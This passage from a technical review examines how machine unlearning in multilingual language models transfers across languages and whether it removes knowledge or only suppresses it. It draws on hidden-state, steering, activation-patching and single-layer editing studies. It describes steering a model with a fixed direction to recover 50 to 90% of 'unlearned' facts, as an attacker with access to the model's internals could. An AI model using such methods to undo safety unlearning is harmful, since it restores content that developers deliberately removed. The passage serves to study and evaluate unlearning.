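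In Aya, unlearning transfers well between largely the same pairs of languages under all three methods, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.92 between their results. The methods differ in how much unlearning transfers, and NPO stands out with very little. NPO also unlearned less in the unlearning language itself, but that explains only part of the gap. It removed 69% of the probability in that language and 9% elsewhere, or about an eighth as much, while plain gradient difference removed closer to a third as much elsewhere.

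Xiang and colleagues did not find this. They repeated their one-language experiments with gradient ascent and NPO, starting from scores that match those of the Gemma models. The table shows the average drops in score for questions in the language the model had learned the facts in.

| Method | Unlearning in that language | Unlearning in another language |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 89 | 29 |
| NPO | 80 | 27 |
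| Gradient ascent | 74 | 57 |

Here NPO transferred about as much as DPO, possibly because of a difference in set-up. In the usual form of NPO, the reference model is the model just before unlearning, so the ratio $r$ between the answer's current and reference probabilities starts at 1 and the gradient weakens from the beginning. Xiang and colleagues instead used the original model, which had never learned the facts, so $r$ starts far above 1 and the gradient stays stronger than that of gradient ascent until the answer is as unlikely as it is under the original model. If Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues used the usual reference, their version of NPO was much weaker.

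Gradient ascent, unusually, had the least effect in the intended language and the most in the others. For facts learned in Chinese, unlearning in English lowered the Chinese score by 79 points, while unlearning in Chinese lowered it by only 40. Some of this transfer may be general damage, which gradient ascent tends to cause, but it is impossible to tell how much without scores for the retained authors from the same runs.

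Transfer also depends on the strength of the unlearning. Li and colleagues ran gradient ascent on English, Spanish and Portuguese questions together at two learning rates, which set the size of each training step. At the lower rate, accuracy in German, French, Hindi and Italian fell by 5 to 20 points. At five times that rate, it fell to 1% or 2% in all four languages, but average accuracy on the history and law questions also dropped, from 59% to 20%. Damaging the model enough can produce almost any amount of transfer, so a transfer figure means little without the matching figure for the retain set.

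In Aya, at least, general damage to the model does not fully explain transfer. Unlearning in Hindi transferred less than unlearning in English, even though it did more damage. Perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly a model predicts it) rose by an average of 1.25 across the ten languages after unlearning in Hindi, compared with 0.55 after unlearning in English.

### Stereotypes

Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues ran a second experiment with a very different result. They turned a collection of stereotypes about nationalities into multiple-choice questions. In one, the prompt is "I know a person who is 'wealthy'", and the options for who the person is are South Korean (the stereotyped answer), three other origins, and "Unknown". They trained Aya, using only the English questions, to prefer "Unknown", and the share of stereotyped answers fell substantially in all ten languages.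 NPO gave similar results, although its unlearning of facts had barely transferred between languages.

Forgetting an author's prize requires the model to stop giving one particular answer, while passing the stereotype test only requires a general habit of choosing "Unknown" when a question asks where somebody comes from. That habit is the same for every stereotype, and it carries easily into another language because the option means the same thing in every language. Better transfer on the stereotype test therefore does not by itself show that stereotypes, which a model absorbs from text in many languages, lie deeper in the shared space than facts about two invented authors.

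Two observations fit this explanation. Without an extra penalty to prevent it, the model gave neutral answers even to unrelated questions, so it was learning a broad habit. Japanese answers also became much more neutral almost regardless of which language was used for unlearning, while the model became noticeably worse at predicting Japanese text. The experiment shows that a trained reluctance to answer can transfer easily between languages, but it doesn't show whether the stereotypes themselves are any weaker. The same doubt applies to the "I don't know" training that produced the largest transfer effects in Qwen and Gemma.

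## What does ordinary unlearning change inside the model?

Question-answering scores cannot show whether a model has lost a fact or has learned not to output it in any language, but the model's hidden states might. Xiang and colleagues looked for this difference after ordinary unlearning, meaning training that may change the weights in every layer. They concluded that this training leaves the shared concept space largely intact and acts mainly in the late layers, which turn the model's answer into words. Their evidence that much of the knowledge survives is strong, but their evidence about where the change happens is weaker.

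### Hidden states before and after unlearning

The team compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the original, which had not been trained on the TOFU authors; a version fine-tuned on all 200 authors; and an unlearned version, made by training the fine-tuned one to say "I don't know" about two of them. They gave each version the forget-set questions and recorded the hidden state of the prompt's last token at every layer.

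The team first compared languages within each version of the model, using the cosine similarity between the states for an English question and for its translation. These similarities were almost the same in the unlearned and fine-tuned models through the early and middle layers, and differed only in the late layers. The team then compared the states for the same question in the same language before and after unlearning. Similarity stayed very high through about the first two-thirds of the layers and then dropped. This held whichever of the five languages the model had learned and unlearned the facts in, although the Chinese states changed somewhat more in the earlier layers.

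Taken at face value, this means that the readers and the lookup still work after unlearning and that only the writers have changed. But the comparison between languages can't establish this, because it would miss a change that affects all languages alike. Suppose unlearning adds the same vector $g$ to the state for an English question and to the state for its German translation. Then

$$(h_{\text{English}} + g) - (h_{\text{German}} + g) = h_{\text{English}} - h_{\text{German}}$$

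and the two states are as far apart as before, however badly $g$ disrupts the layers that follow.

The before-and-after comparison would detect such a shift, but it is hard to say what counts as a small one. For two states scaled to length 1, the distance is

$$\lVert a - b \rVert = \sqrt{2\,(1 - \cos(a, b))}$$

so a similarity of 0.99 corresponds to a distance of 0.14. If two unrelated questions had a similarity of 0.90, for example, they would be only 0.45 apart. A change that leaves the similarity at 0.99 would then be almost a third as large as the difference between two unrelated questions.

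The drop in the late layers would appear whether unlearning had removed the facts or suppressed them. When asked which genre Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is best known for, the fine-tuned model begins its answer with his name, and the unlearned model replies "I'm not familiar with that topic." Their late hidden states at the end of the question have to differ because one model is about to write "Basil" and the other "I'm". Neither is about to write the genre, "French literature". The fine-tuned model may not retrieve the genre until several words into its answer, and the hidden states at that point might have changed in other layers. The hidden states at his name in the question, where English models gather much of their information about a subject, might also have changed in other layers.

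The analysis also lacks a retain model, one that learned about only the other 198 authors. Such a model would process these questions in much the same way as the fine-tuned model, so their middle-layer states might also be very similar. High similarity could therefore occur even if unlearning had removed the knowledge.

### Changes that begin earlier

Xiang and colleagues also plotted the hidden states in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the points vary most. The pattern in these plots is less clear. For Chinese questions, the hidden states of the fine-tuned and unlearned models form separate clusters as early as layer 10 of 28. For English questions, they often stay in one broad cluster, though the two models' states for any given question are some distance apart. German, Russian and Turkish mostly resemble English.

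To measure these shifts, the team split the change for each question $i$ at layer $\ell$ into a part common to all forget-set questions and a part specific to that question:

$$h^{\text{unlearned}}_{i,\ell} - h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{i,\ell} = g_\ell + \varepsilon_{i,\ell}$$

For most languages, the common part $g_\ell$ is about the same size at every layer, while the specific part $\varepsilon_{i,\ell}$ starts small and grows sharply near the output. So unlearning moves the early and middle states slightly, and in the same direction for every question. The late growth may just come from the change in wording, because the refusals all begin similarly but the answers they replace do not. Chinese is again the exception, with a common shift that rises steeply between about layers 8 and 18, in the middle of the network, where the shared concept space should be.

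In these plots, the unlearned model is far from the original model from the earliest layers on. The team takes this as a further sign that unlearning reorganised or suppressed the knowledge without removing it, since a model with the knowledge removed should resemble one that was never trained on it. But the unlearned model must still retain facts about 198 authors and answer in the TOFU style, so even perfect unlearning would not return it to the original state. The distance is therefore weak evidence either way.

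The hidden states differ most in the late layers, but the weights responsible may be in earlier ones. Each layer adds to the hidden state it receives, so the change at layer 25 includes the changes in all the earlier layers' contributions. A layer whose own weights are unchanged can also contribute something different because its input has changed. For example, if unlearning altered the weights of layer 8 so that the model recognised an author's name slightly differently, the effect might be barely visible at layer 8 and large at layer 25.

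### Undoing the change

The steering test avoids most of these problems because it checks whether the answers come back. The team chose different authors from the retain set and trained a separate copy of the fine-tuned model to unlearn them. They compared this copy with the fine-tuned model on English questions about those authors to get a direction for the typical effect of unlearning. They then applied the reverse of this direction to the model that had unlearned the original two authors. Xiang and colleagues report that this restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and about 90% in Gemma 2 9B.

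At any given layer, the direction is the same for every question, and it comes from questions about other people. It cannot contain Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace or prize, so those facts must have come from the model. One successful recovery is enough to prove suppression, so the test proves that the recovered facts were suppressed.

The direction also worked in the other languages, although it was computed only from English questions. With a direction computed from Chinese questions instead, recovery in Qwen ranged from 38% for Russian to 68% for English. Random directions helped a little, perhaps because a strong enough disturbance weakens the effect of unlearning, but much less than the computed direction.

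The exact percentages are less certain. The team tuned the steering strength on the forget set to get an upper bound on what an attacker with access to the model's internals could recover. With only forty questions, the best result will be partly luck. A model that no longer refuses may also guess, and some TOFU answers, such as an author's genre, are easy to guess. Steering a retain model in the same way would show how much of the score comes from guessing. In Qwen, the team tested the random directions at the strength that suited the real direction, so the random ones might have done better with their own tuning. Even together, these problems seem unlikely to produce a 90% recovery if the facts were gone. The half that did not come back in Qwen is harder to interpret, because steering with a single fixed direction is crude and the remaining facts may need a different direction.

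Steering also recovers knowledge after unlearning methods that don't train the model to imitate a refusal such as "I don't know". In Gemma, it recovered 42% to 81% of the knowledge after gradient ascent, depending on the language, and 51% to 69% after NPO. Both methods seem to work partly through a general shift that steering can reverse.

### How forgetting can spread without removal

If the same direction suppresses answers in every language, forgetting can reach every language while the knowledge stays where it was. A simplified model makes this clear. Let $h_{i,q}$ be the hidden state for question $i$ in language $q$ before unlearning, and let unlearning change it to

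$$h'_{i,q} = h_{i,q} + a_{i,q}\, g$$

where $g$ is the shared direction and $a_{i,q}$ is how strongly the question triggers it. Wherever $a_{i,q}$ is large, the model stops giving the answer. The first term still carries whatever it carried about the fact. Transfer of forgetting then depends on how easily a question in another language sets off the trigger, and it tells us nothing about the knowledge itself.

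This would explain why unlearning in English could wipe out more than half of what Qwen had learned only in Turkish. The model could learn to react to the author even from English questions it could rarely answer.

The trigger has to be fairly specific, because scores for the other authors fell much less. When a model had learned and unlearned the facts in the same language, its score fell by 77 to 95 points for the forgotten authors and by 6 to 11 for the retained ones. So the model must recognise the two forgotten authors when their names appear in another language, either from the spelling or from a shared representation of the person. In the second case, the suppression depends on the shared concept space, but only as an input, since a late layer can respond to an author's representation without altering it.

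That may also resolve an inconsistency in the paper. Xiang and colleagues explain transfer by arguing that unlearning in one language disrupts the representations that other languages share, but their layer-by-layer analysis finds those representations largely intact. Both can be true if unlearning changes how later layers respond to the shared representations. Unlearning might instead shift the whole shared space slightly in one direction, which the comparison between languages would not detect. The steering test cannot distinguish between these explanations because it worked in both the middle and later layers.

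Either way, forgetting in other languages doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Forgetting spread further between languages in Gemma than in Qwen, yet Gemma is the model in which steering recovered nearly everything. Two models, each with its own tuning, can't establish a rule, but forgetting can evidently spread widely between languages even when nearly all the knowledge is suppressed rather than removed.

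### A parallel case: toxic text

Suppression that crosses languages is easier to see in research on toxic output, where nobody expects the model to lose its knowledge of toxic words. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO to train several multilingual models on about 24,600 pairs of English texts, one toxic and one harmless. They then gave the models prompts in 17 languages that tend to elicit abuse, and sampled 25 continuations of each. In mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance that at least one continuation was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. In Aya-23 8B it fell less, from 56.8% to 23.2%, possibly because the team trained only a small set of added weights in the larger models.

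Their explanation concerns the neurons in the feed-forward parts of mGPT. Each neuron $i$ has an activation $m_i$, which depends on the input, and a fixed output vector $v_i$, and a feed-forward part adds

$$\sum_i m_i v_i$$

to the hidden state. Using a classifier trained on English comments, the team found 100 neurons whose output vectors point in a toxic direction, 36 of which were active on the English prompts. When they converted the output vectors into words, several gave related terms in many languages at once. One, for example, raised the probability of sexual vocabulary in English, Spanish, Russian and other languages. The same neurons were active on toxic prompts in many of the 17 languages, and after the English training their activations fell across all of them.

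The team also turned down the 36 neurons without any training. The model has 196,608 such neurons, yet average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Turning up four of the 36 made the model continue harmless prompts in Chinese, French and Spanish with obscene text. So a handful of shared neurons can control a behaviour in many languages, and turning them down leaves their output vectors, and the vocabulary in them, intact.

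But a neuron that can control toxicity when pushed hard may contribute little to what training does. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this in English on four other models. They set the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations and changed nothing else. This achieved only 2.5% to 24% of the toxicity reduction from full training. The rest came from small shifts across all the feed-forward neurons, about half of which moved the model towards toxicity. The output vectors barely changed, with a similarity of 0.99 before and after training. Yang and colleagues describe tiny weight changes that add up through the network, with a net effect that grows towards the last layers. Accumulation of this kind would make Qwen's hidden states diverge late even if unlearning had altered weights throughout.

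In mGPT, toxicity fell most in languages whose sentences have hidden states close to those of their English translations (the correlation was 0.73), and least in languages such as Hindi, Korean and Czech. English unlearning might produce the same pattern if it removed a fact from a shared space, but here the pattern comes from training that appears to reduce the activity of shared neurons. A correlation between transfer and how closely languages align therefore also cannot show whether unlearning removed a fact or suppressed it.

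Toxicity is a broad tendency, unlike a fact about one writer, so the parallel shows only that such a mechanism is possible. Suppression also does not always transfer across languages. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which training a model to refuse malicious instructions transferred poorly, even to Chinese.

### Restoring parts of the model

To find out which components cause the forgetting, one can put parts of the original model back. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, did this in English with Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. Their experiment has an advantage over those with TOFU, because the knowledge came from the models' original training. For each model they chose ten familiar concepts, such as Harry Potter or the Olympic Games, and took 6,000 passages about each from the model's training data or a close replica of it.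 They unlearned the concepts with DPO and gradient difference, restored one kind of component at a time, and measured how far the model's predictions returned to the original:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the restored model}}{\text{error of the unlearned model}}$$

The error is the mean squared difference from the original model's token scores over the next 30 tokens. A recovery of 0 means restoring the component made no difference, and 1 means the predictions matched the original model's again. The last column comes from a stricter version of the test in which the other components could not change in response.

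| Restored component | Best recovery | Recovery with the other components held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of the neurons | Below 0.001 | Very small |
| Output of the attention parts | Above 0.3 | About 0.08 (Llama-2), 0.2 (OLMo) |
| Activations of the neurons in the last layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Attention outputs and activations together | Above 0.9 | Not applicable |

Hong and colleagues conclude that unlearning leaves the stored knowledge intact and changes how the model retrieves it, mainly through the activations in the last few layers. This agrees well with the Qwen results. The first row is good evidence that changes to the output vectors did not cause the forgetting. But the activations that the team restored came from the original model, which still knew the facts, so they may already have contained the answer.

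An experiment in *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is a serious problem. The researchers took Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on all the TOFU authors, and copied its hidden state for the next word into a retain model that had never learned about the authors in question. The retain model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly by itself, because so much of a TOFU answer is predictable, and 100% with the copied state. Copying the last layer's state would succeed trivially, but copying often worked from an intermediate layer onwards. The layers after that one only read out an answer that the state already contains, and a model that never learned the fact can do this as well as any other.

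Restoring the original activations in Llama-2's last layers may therefore bring back the answer even if the unlearned model no longer stores the fact. The steering test avoids this problem because it uses a fixed direction derived from questions about other authors, which doesn't contain the answer.

The results of Kim and colleagues also make the boundary between "middle" and "late" layers less useful, because the layer at which the answer was complete varied widely from one token to the next. A change at a given depth could come after the model has retrieved one fact but before it has retrieved another. It would then suppress the first fact and interfere with retrieving the second. Averages over forty questions would hide this difference.

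Hong and colleagues also found that, with all four unlearning methods they tried, the models' answers to unrelated questions drifted further from the originals as unlearning progressed. This is consistent with a change to the general machinery for retrieving facts. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe the same trade-off. Existing methods in their experiments tended either to leave knowledge that could be recovered by emphasising keywords in the prompt, or to damage the model's general abilities. Qwen's knowledge of other authors was damaged less, perhaps because its training included ten retain-set examples for every forget-set example.

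### How deep does ordinary unlearning go?

Not all ordinary unlearning is equally shallow. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, compared 150 unlearned versions of a small Llama model with 1 billion parameters, using the 10% split of TOFU in English. They copied the unlearned model's hidden states, one layer at a time, into the fine-tuned model that still knew everything, and measured how much the probability of the correct name or title fell. Then they compared this with the fall that a retain model's states cause:

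$$\text{erasure at layer } \ell = \frac{\text{fall with the unlearned model's state}}{\text{fall with the retain model's state}}$$

They limited the ratio to between 0 and 1 and averaged it over the layers, giving more weight to layers where the retain model's states cause a larger fall. A score of 0 means the fine-tuned model can still recover the fact from the unlearned model's states, and 1 means it can recover the fact no better from those states than from the states of a model that never learned it. A threshold of 0.77 best separated models that had learned the facts from models that had not. The table gives the score for the version of each method that did best on a combined measure of forgetting, privacy and general ability.

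| Method | Depth score |
|---|---|
| Plain training to say "I don't know" | 0.25 |
| Gradient difference | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.62 |
| RMU | 0.67 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 0.69 |
| DPO with plausible false answers | 0.82 |

Plain "I don't know" training is close to pure suppression. In one such model, the score was 0.62 for yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 for names, titles and biographical details. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" works as a kind of negation when the right answer is "yes" but is unrelated in meaning to a person's name, so training changes only the output.

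The DPO figure looks harder to reconcile with the late, reversible change in Qwen, which came from a version of the same method. Training strength may be one reason for the difference. When Lee and colleagues increased the learning rate for NPO by a factor of 2.5, its depth score rose from 0.62 to 0.82. Xiang and colleagues used a learning rate half as high as the lowest in that study, on a much larger model and with only two authors to forget. Their finding may therefore be specific to light unlearning of a few facts.

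A high depth score also does not prove that the fact was removed. If the copied state carries a signal to withhold the answer, the fine-tuned model will give the answer a lower probability even though the fact is still there. The low scores are more informative, because a state that had lost the fact would make it harder for the fine-tuned model to produce the answer.

The study also gives a reason to distrust tests that only look at hidden states. In one DPO model, the answer "historical fiction" seemed to have vanished when tested with the logit lens, which gave an erasure score of 0.80, but copying the states gave only 0.21. Unlearning had apparently shifted the states so that the answer could no longer be decoded with the final matrix but could still be decoded by the fine-tuned model's remaining layers. Across the study, a measure of overall similarity between hidden states did worse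 still. It scored 0.65 at distinguishing models that had learned the facts from models that had not, where 0.5 is chance, while copying the states scored 0.97.

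## What happens when unlearning is confined to early, middle or late layers?

An experimenter can confine unlearning to one layer by freezing all the others, then measure how much the model forgets. If the three-stage account of multilingual processing is right, only an edit in the middle layers should damage the model's knowledge of a fact in every language at once. Li and colleagues, whose chemistry questions were used above to measure transfer from English and Hindi, ran this experiment and based a method on it called MUTE ("multilingual unlearning via targeted erasure").

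### How MUTE chooses a layer

MUTE looks for layers where a question produces similar hidden states whatever language it is in. It relies on two measures. The first, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares patterns. For each language $a$, it takes the last token's hidden state for every question in a set and builds a table $K_a$ of how much each question's state overlaps with every other question's. After centring the tables, so that every row and column averages zero, it computes

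$$\text{CKA}(a, b) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_a[i,j]\, K_b[i,j]}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_a[i,j]^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_b[i,j]^2}}$$

The result is 1 if the questions form the same pattern in both languages. A layer's alignment score is the average result over all pairs of languages.

The second measure, the linguistic regions development score (LRDS), captures how far hidden states cluster by language:

$$\text{LRDS} = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(h_p, h_q) \mid \text{same language}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(h_p, h_q) \mid \text{different languages}\big]$$

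Here $h_p$ and $h_q$ are the hidden states of two different questions, averaged over their tokens. A score of zero means that the hidden states of two unrelated questions are no more similar when the questions are in the same language than when they are in different languages.

Each measure covers a weakness of the other. Two languages could have a CKA of 1 even if they occupied entirely separate regions of the hidden states, but LRDS would detect the separation. LRDS is calculated without comparing a question with its translation, so a layer that carried no meaning could score zero, but its CKA would be low.

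A layer qualifies if its alignment is at least the average over all layers and its LRDS is at most $\alpha$ times the lowest LRDS of any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average alignment is 0.647 and the lowest LRDS is 0.0039. With $\alpha = 2.5$, the limit for LRDS is just under 0.01, and layers 8 to 23 of the 32 meet both conditions. MUTE then picks the earliest of these layers whose alignment is close to the maximum, which is layer 9. The reasoning is that a disruption there passes through all the later layers, which prevents the model from rebuilding the concept.

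The value of $\alpha$ is chosen by eye. Li and colleagues recommend plotting the two measures and choosing $\alpha$ to cover the flat stretch before LRDS rises sharply. They used 2.5 for Llama, 4.4 for BLOOM and 1.5 for Qwen. With 2.0 instead of 2.5, Llama's region would end at layer 17, although layer 9 would still qualify.

A low LRDS also doesn't mean that a layer has discarded the language. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a part common to all text, a part for the language and a part for the question, all at right angles, with squared lengths $C$, $L$ and $Q$. Then

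$$\text{LRDS} = \frac{C + L}{C + L + Q} - \frac{C}{C + L + Q} = \frac{L}{C + L + Q}$$

If the common part makes up 99% of the hidden states' squared length, LRDS cannot exceed 0.01, even if the remaining 1% encodes only language. Hidden states do have a large common part, so a layer can pass the test while a simple classifier can still tell the languages apart, as Martins and Dunn found in a smaller Llama model.

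### Editing one layer of Llama

Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the 203 chemistry questions and about 2,000 history and law questions, each in seven languages. They then applied RMU, which pushes hidden states towards a random vector, changing the weights of only a single layer. The forget set was the chemistry questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and the retain set was the history and law questions in the same languages. The unlearning used no questions in German, French, Hindi or Italian. The table gives average accuracy.

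| Edited layer | Chemistry, all seven languages | History and law, three unlearning languages | History and law, four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 69% | 52% |
| 2 | 1% | 47% | 3% |
| 4 | 1% | 62% | 32% |
| 9 | 1% | 65% | 47% |
| 16 | 0% | 67% | 50% |
| 30 | 74% | 69% | 52% |

Unlearning at layer 2 removed the chemistry answers, but it also removed nearly everything else in the languages not used for unlearning. Accuracy on history and law fell from 58% to 1% in German and from 62% to 0% in Italian. Unlearning at layer 30 removed nothing, even in English. Unlearning at layer 9 or 16 reduced chemistry accuracy to between 0% and 2% in every language and preserved most of the model's knowledge of history and law. German accuracy on those two subjects, for example, was still 49% after the edit to layer 9 and 56% after the edit to layer 16.

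Unlearning in a different set of three languages, German, French and Italian, gave similar results. Editing layer 9 again reduced chemistry accuracy to about 1% in all seven languages, and average accuracy on history and law was 54%, compared with 55% before.

This is much more transfer than the same team got from gradient ascent on all layers, which achieved transfer only by ruining the model's performance in history and law. But some of the advantage may come from the method rather than the choice of layer, because RMU has a retain term and plain gradient ascent has none. Running RMU on all layers with the same three languages would have separated the two effects.

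Li and colleagues explain the collapse at layer 2 by saying that shallow layers hold basic representations that every language needs. The retain term suggests a more specific explanation, because it protects hidden states only for English, Spanish and Portuguese text. At layer 2, the hidden state for a German history question still mostly reflects its German words, so protecting the state for the English version does little for it. By layer 9, the two states are similar, so protecting one largely protects the other. If this is right, the result is good evidence for a shared space, but the damage at layer 2 comes from the choice of retain set as much as from the depth. Adding German text to the retain set should then prevent much of the German collapse.

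### Other methods and models

Early edits are much less harmful with a different unlearning method. SimNPO is a version of NPO that drops the comparison with a frozen copy of the model and divides the log-probability of an answer by its length $|y|$. It minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

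where $\gamma$ is a fixed margin. The team also tried SLUG, which computes the gradient once and takes a single large step, here only in one layer's attention weights. The table shows averages over the seven languages, again for Llama.

| Method | Edited layer | Chemistry | History and law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | None | 75% | 59% |
| SimNPO | 2 | 1% | 55% |
| SimNPO | 3 | 1% | 60% |
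| SimNPO | 9 | 0% | 59% |
| SimNPO | 18 | 4% | 58% |
| SimNPO | 30 | 69% | 58% |
| SLUG | 3 or 9 | 0% | 0% |
| SLUG | 18 | 42% | 36% |
| SLUG | 20 | 35% | 31% |
| SLUG | 30 | 75% | 60% |

SimNPO worked about as well at layer 3 as at layer 9, although layer 3 is well outside the region that MUTE selects. After an edit to layer 2, German accuracy on history and law was 51% with SimNPO, compared with 1% with RMU. So early layers can be edited without severely damaging performance in the other languages.

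SLUG reduced accuracy on the material it was meant to remove only slightly more than on the material it was meant to keep. At layer 20, its best setting according to Li and colleagues, the model lost 53% of its accuracy on chemistry and 47% on history and law. MUTE's rule for SLUG is to use the deepest qualifying layer, which would be layer 23, not 20.

The results for Qwen-2.5-7B fit the selection rule even less well. Layers 19 to 24 of 28 qualify, and MUTE uses layer 19. The team applied RMU in the same three unlearning languages and tested the model in twelve.

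| Edited layer | In the selected region? | Chemistry | History and law |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 42.6% | 14.8% |
| 2 | No | 0.3% | 4.9% |
| 12 | No | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| 15 | No | 28.2% | 13.3% |
| 19 | Yes | 15.8% | 13.3% |
| 23 | Yes | 33.7% | 14.0% |

Editing layer 12 removed nearly all the chemistry answers, while editing layer 19 left more than a third of them. Editing layer 12 also lowered overall accuracy on history and law by 1.6 points more than editing layer 19 did, but the loss was uneven across languages, and accuracy in Indonesian and Japanese fell by half. Editing layer 23 caused little forgetting even though it is inside the selected region, and Li and colleagues class it as a deep layer where unlearning fails. Forgetting also doesn't change smoothly with depth, since editing layer 15 caused less of it than editing the tested layers on either side.

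The BLOOM results add little evidence because the model scored below chance even after fine-tuning. It averaged 14% on chemistry and 8% on history and law, while random guessing among the four options would score 25%. Editing layer 2 or layer 5 wiped out the chemistry answers, with similar losses in history and law. Editing layer 15, which is well inside the selected region of layers 5 to 22, preserved less history and law than editing layer 2 did.

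Across the three models, the two measures do not reliably identify the best layer. In Llama, too, layer 16 had slightly better averages than layer 9. But the results do show that editing one layer in the first half of the model, with training on three languages, can stop the answers in all the other languages.

That result is a weaker test of shared concepts than it seems. Chemistry questions contain formulas, numbers and units that look the same in every language, so even an early layer could respond to "NaCl" in a Hindi question without a shared representation of meaning. The retain set covers only history and law, so a model that got worse at all chemistry could still pass. The TOFU experiments are stricter in this respect because the model must forget two authors and retain 198 others. Testing the model on other chemistry questions that it should still answer would show whether MUTE had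 affected particular facts or the whole subject.

### Why do late edits fail?

All three methods failed at layer 30 of Llama. Li and colleagues explain that the earlier layers have already retrieved the knowledge by then, and the late layers only turn it into text. That would explain why a late edit cannot remove a fact, but not why it cannot suppress one, since editing a layer that helps produce the answer should be able to change the answer.

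For RMU, there is a more mundane possibility. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, studied English models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that RMU becomes less effective in the middle and late layers. RMU tries to turn the hidden state $h$ into $cu$, a random direction $u$ of length 1 multiplied by a fixed number $c$. Since

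$$\lVert h - c\,u \rVert \ge \lVert h \rVert - c,$$

the loss cannot approach zero while $h$ is much longer than $c$. A late layer is in a poor position to shorten $h$, because it can change only its own contribution to a vector that all the earlier layers have built up. Dang, Pham and colleagues found that training fails to converge in this situation. When they let $c$ grow with the length of the hidden states, unlearning worked at most layers.

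Li and colleagues scaled their random vector to the typical length of hidden states, which avoids the problem if they did so separately for each layer. However, they chose the training settings that worked best at the target layer and used them at every depth. They report that late edits also failed with other learning rates, regularisation strengths and numbers of training steps, but they do not mention trying other values of $c$.

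SimNPO has no such coefficient and also failed at layer 30, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Even so, the same settings may not produce equally strong edits at different layers. Dang, Pham and colleagues added a fixed disturbance to a hidden state and found that deeper layers were less sensitive to it. They infer that unlearning there needs a stronger intervention. The effect of an edit to layer 9 can also grow through more than twenty later layers, while an edit to layer 30 has almost none after it. The experiments therefore show that unlearning is hard in late layers, but not that it is impossible.

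### Did the middle-layer edit remove the facts?

A score of 0% to 2% is odd evidence for Li and colleagues' claim that editing the selected layer achieves genuine removal. A model that knew nothing about chemistry but picked one of the four options would be right about a quarter of the time. Even Llama before fine-tuning, which apparently often failed to give an answer in the expected form, scored between 3% and 12%.

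The main evidence for removal comes from the logit lens, which decodes hidden states as if they came from the last layer. The table shows the resulting probability of the correct answer.

| Questions | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned | After editing layer 2 | After editing layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, English | 23.0% | 29.4% | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Chemistry, Hindi | 21.9% | 25.4% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
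| History and law, English | 22.4% | 32.3% | 31.7% | 32.2% |
| History and law, Hindi | 25.1% | 30.1% | 3.5% | 29.6% |

Before fine-tuning, the correct answer got a little under a quarter of the probability, about what guessing among four options would give. Removing what the model had learned should bring the English figure for chemistry back to about 23%, but it fell to 1.5%. If the three wrong options were about as likely as the right one, all four together had only 6% of the probability, so the model was unlikely to give any of them. Unlearning therefore seems to have disrupted the model's ability to answer, rather than returning it to its state before fine-tuning.

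The other rows support this reading. After the edit to layer 2, the figure for Hindi questions on history and law dropped to 3.5%, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the edit damaged the model's ability to represent anything in Hindi. They take the equally low figures for chemistry after the edit to layer 9 as a sign that the knowledge was removed. A low readout alone does not show which of these happened. The readout is also a weak measure of what the model knows, because fine-tuning raised English accuracy on chemistry from 12% to 86% but raised the readout by only 6 points.

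We would expect RMU to cause this kind of disruption. Dang, Pham and colleagues analyse the case in which RMU works perfectly and every token of a forget-set text ends up near the same vector $cu$. The later layers then receive almost no information about the question. They predict that the model will have low confidence and give "wrong or nonsense responses", whether or not its weights still contain the answer.

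The unedited layers may well still contain the chemistry answers. The fine-tuning that taught the model these answers changed weights in every layer, but unlearning changed only one of the 32, so whatever the other 31 had learned about the questions is still there. Some of it may be useless without the edited layer, but nobody has shown that. Li and colleagues did not try to recover the answers by further training or steering, and their discussion of removal and suppression rests on the logit lens. SimNPO at layer 9 may be more likely to have removed the answers, because it doesn't deliberately scramble the hidden state, but they report only its accuracy, which was 0% in all seven languages.

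### Where hidden states differ and where weights change

In MUTE, unlearning confined to the late layers does nothing. This seems to conflict with the finding of Xiang and colleagues that ordinary unlearning leaves the early and middle layers mostly intact and shows up in the late ones.

Xiang and colleagues let every weight change and checked which hidden states differed afterwards, while Li and colleagues chose which weights could change and checked the model's answers. Hidden states that differ mainly in the late layers can result from weight changes in much earlier layers, because the effect can grow from layer to layer.

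In the SimNPO experiment, for example, the loss depends only on the output, yet training could satisfy it by changing layer 9 alone. From layer 10 onwards, the edited model has the same weights as the original, but its late hidden states must differ because it gives different answers. Someone who looked only at those states might wrongly conclude that unlearning had changed the late layers' weights.

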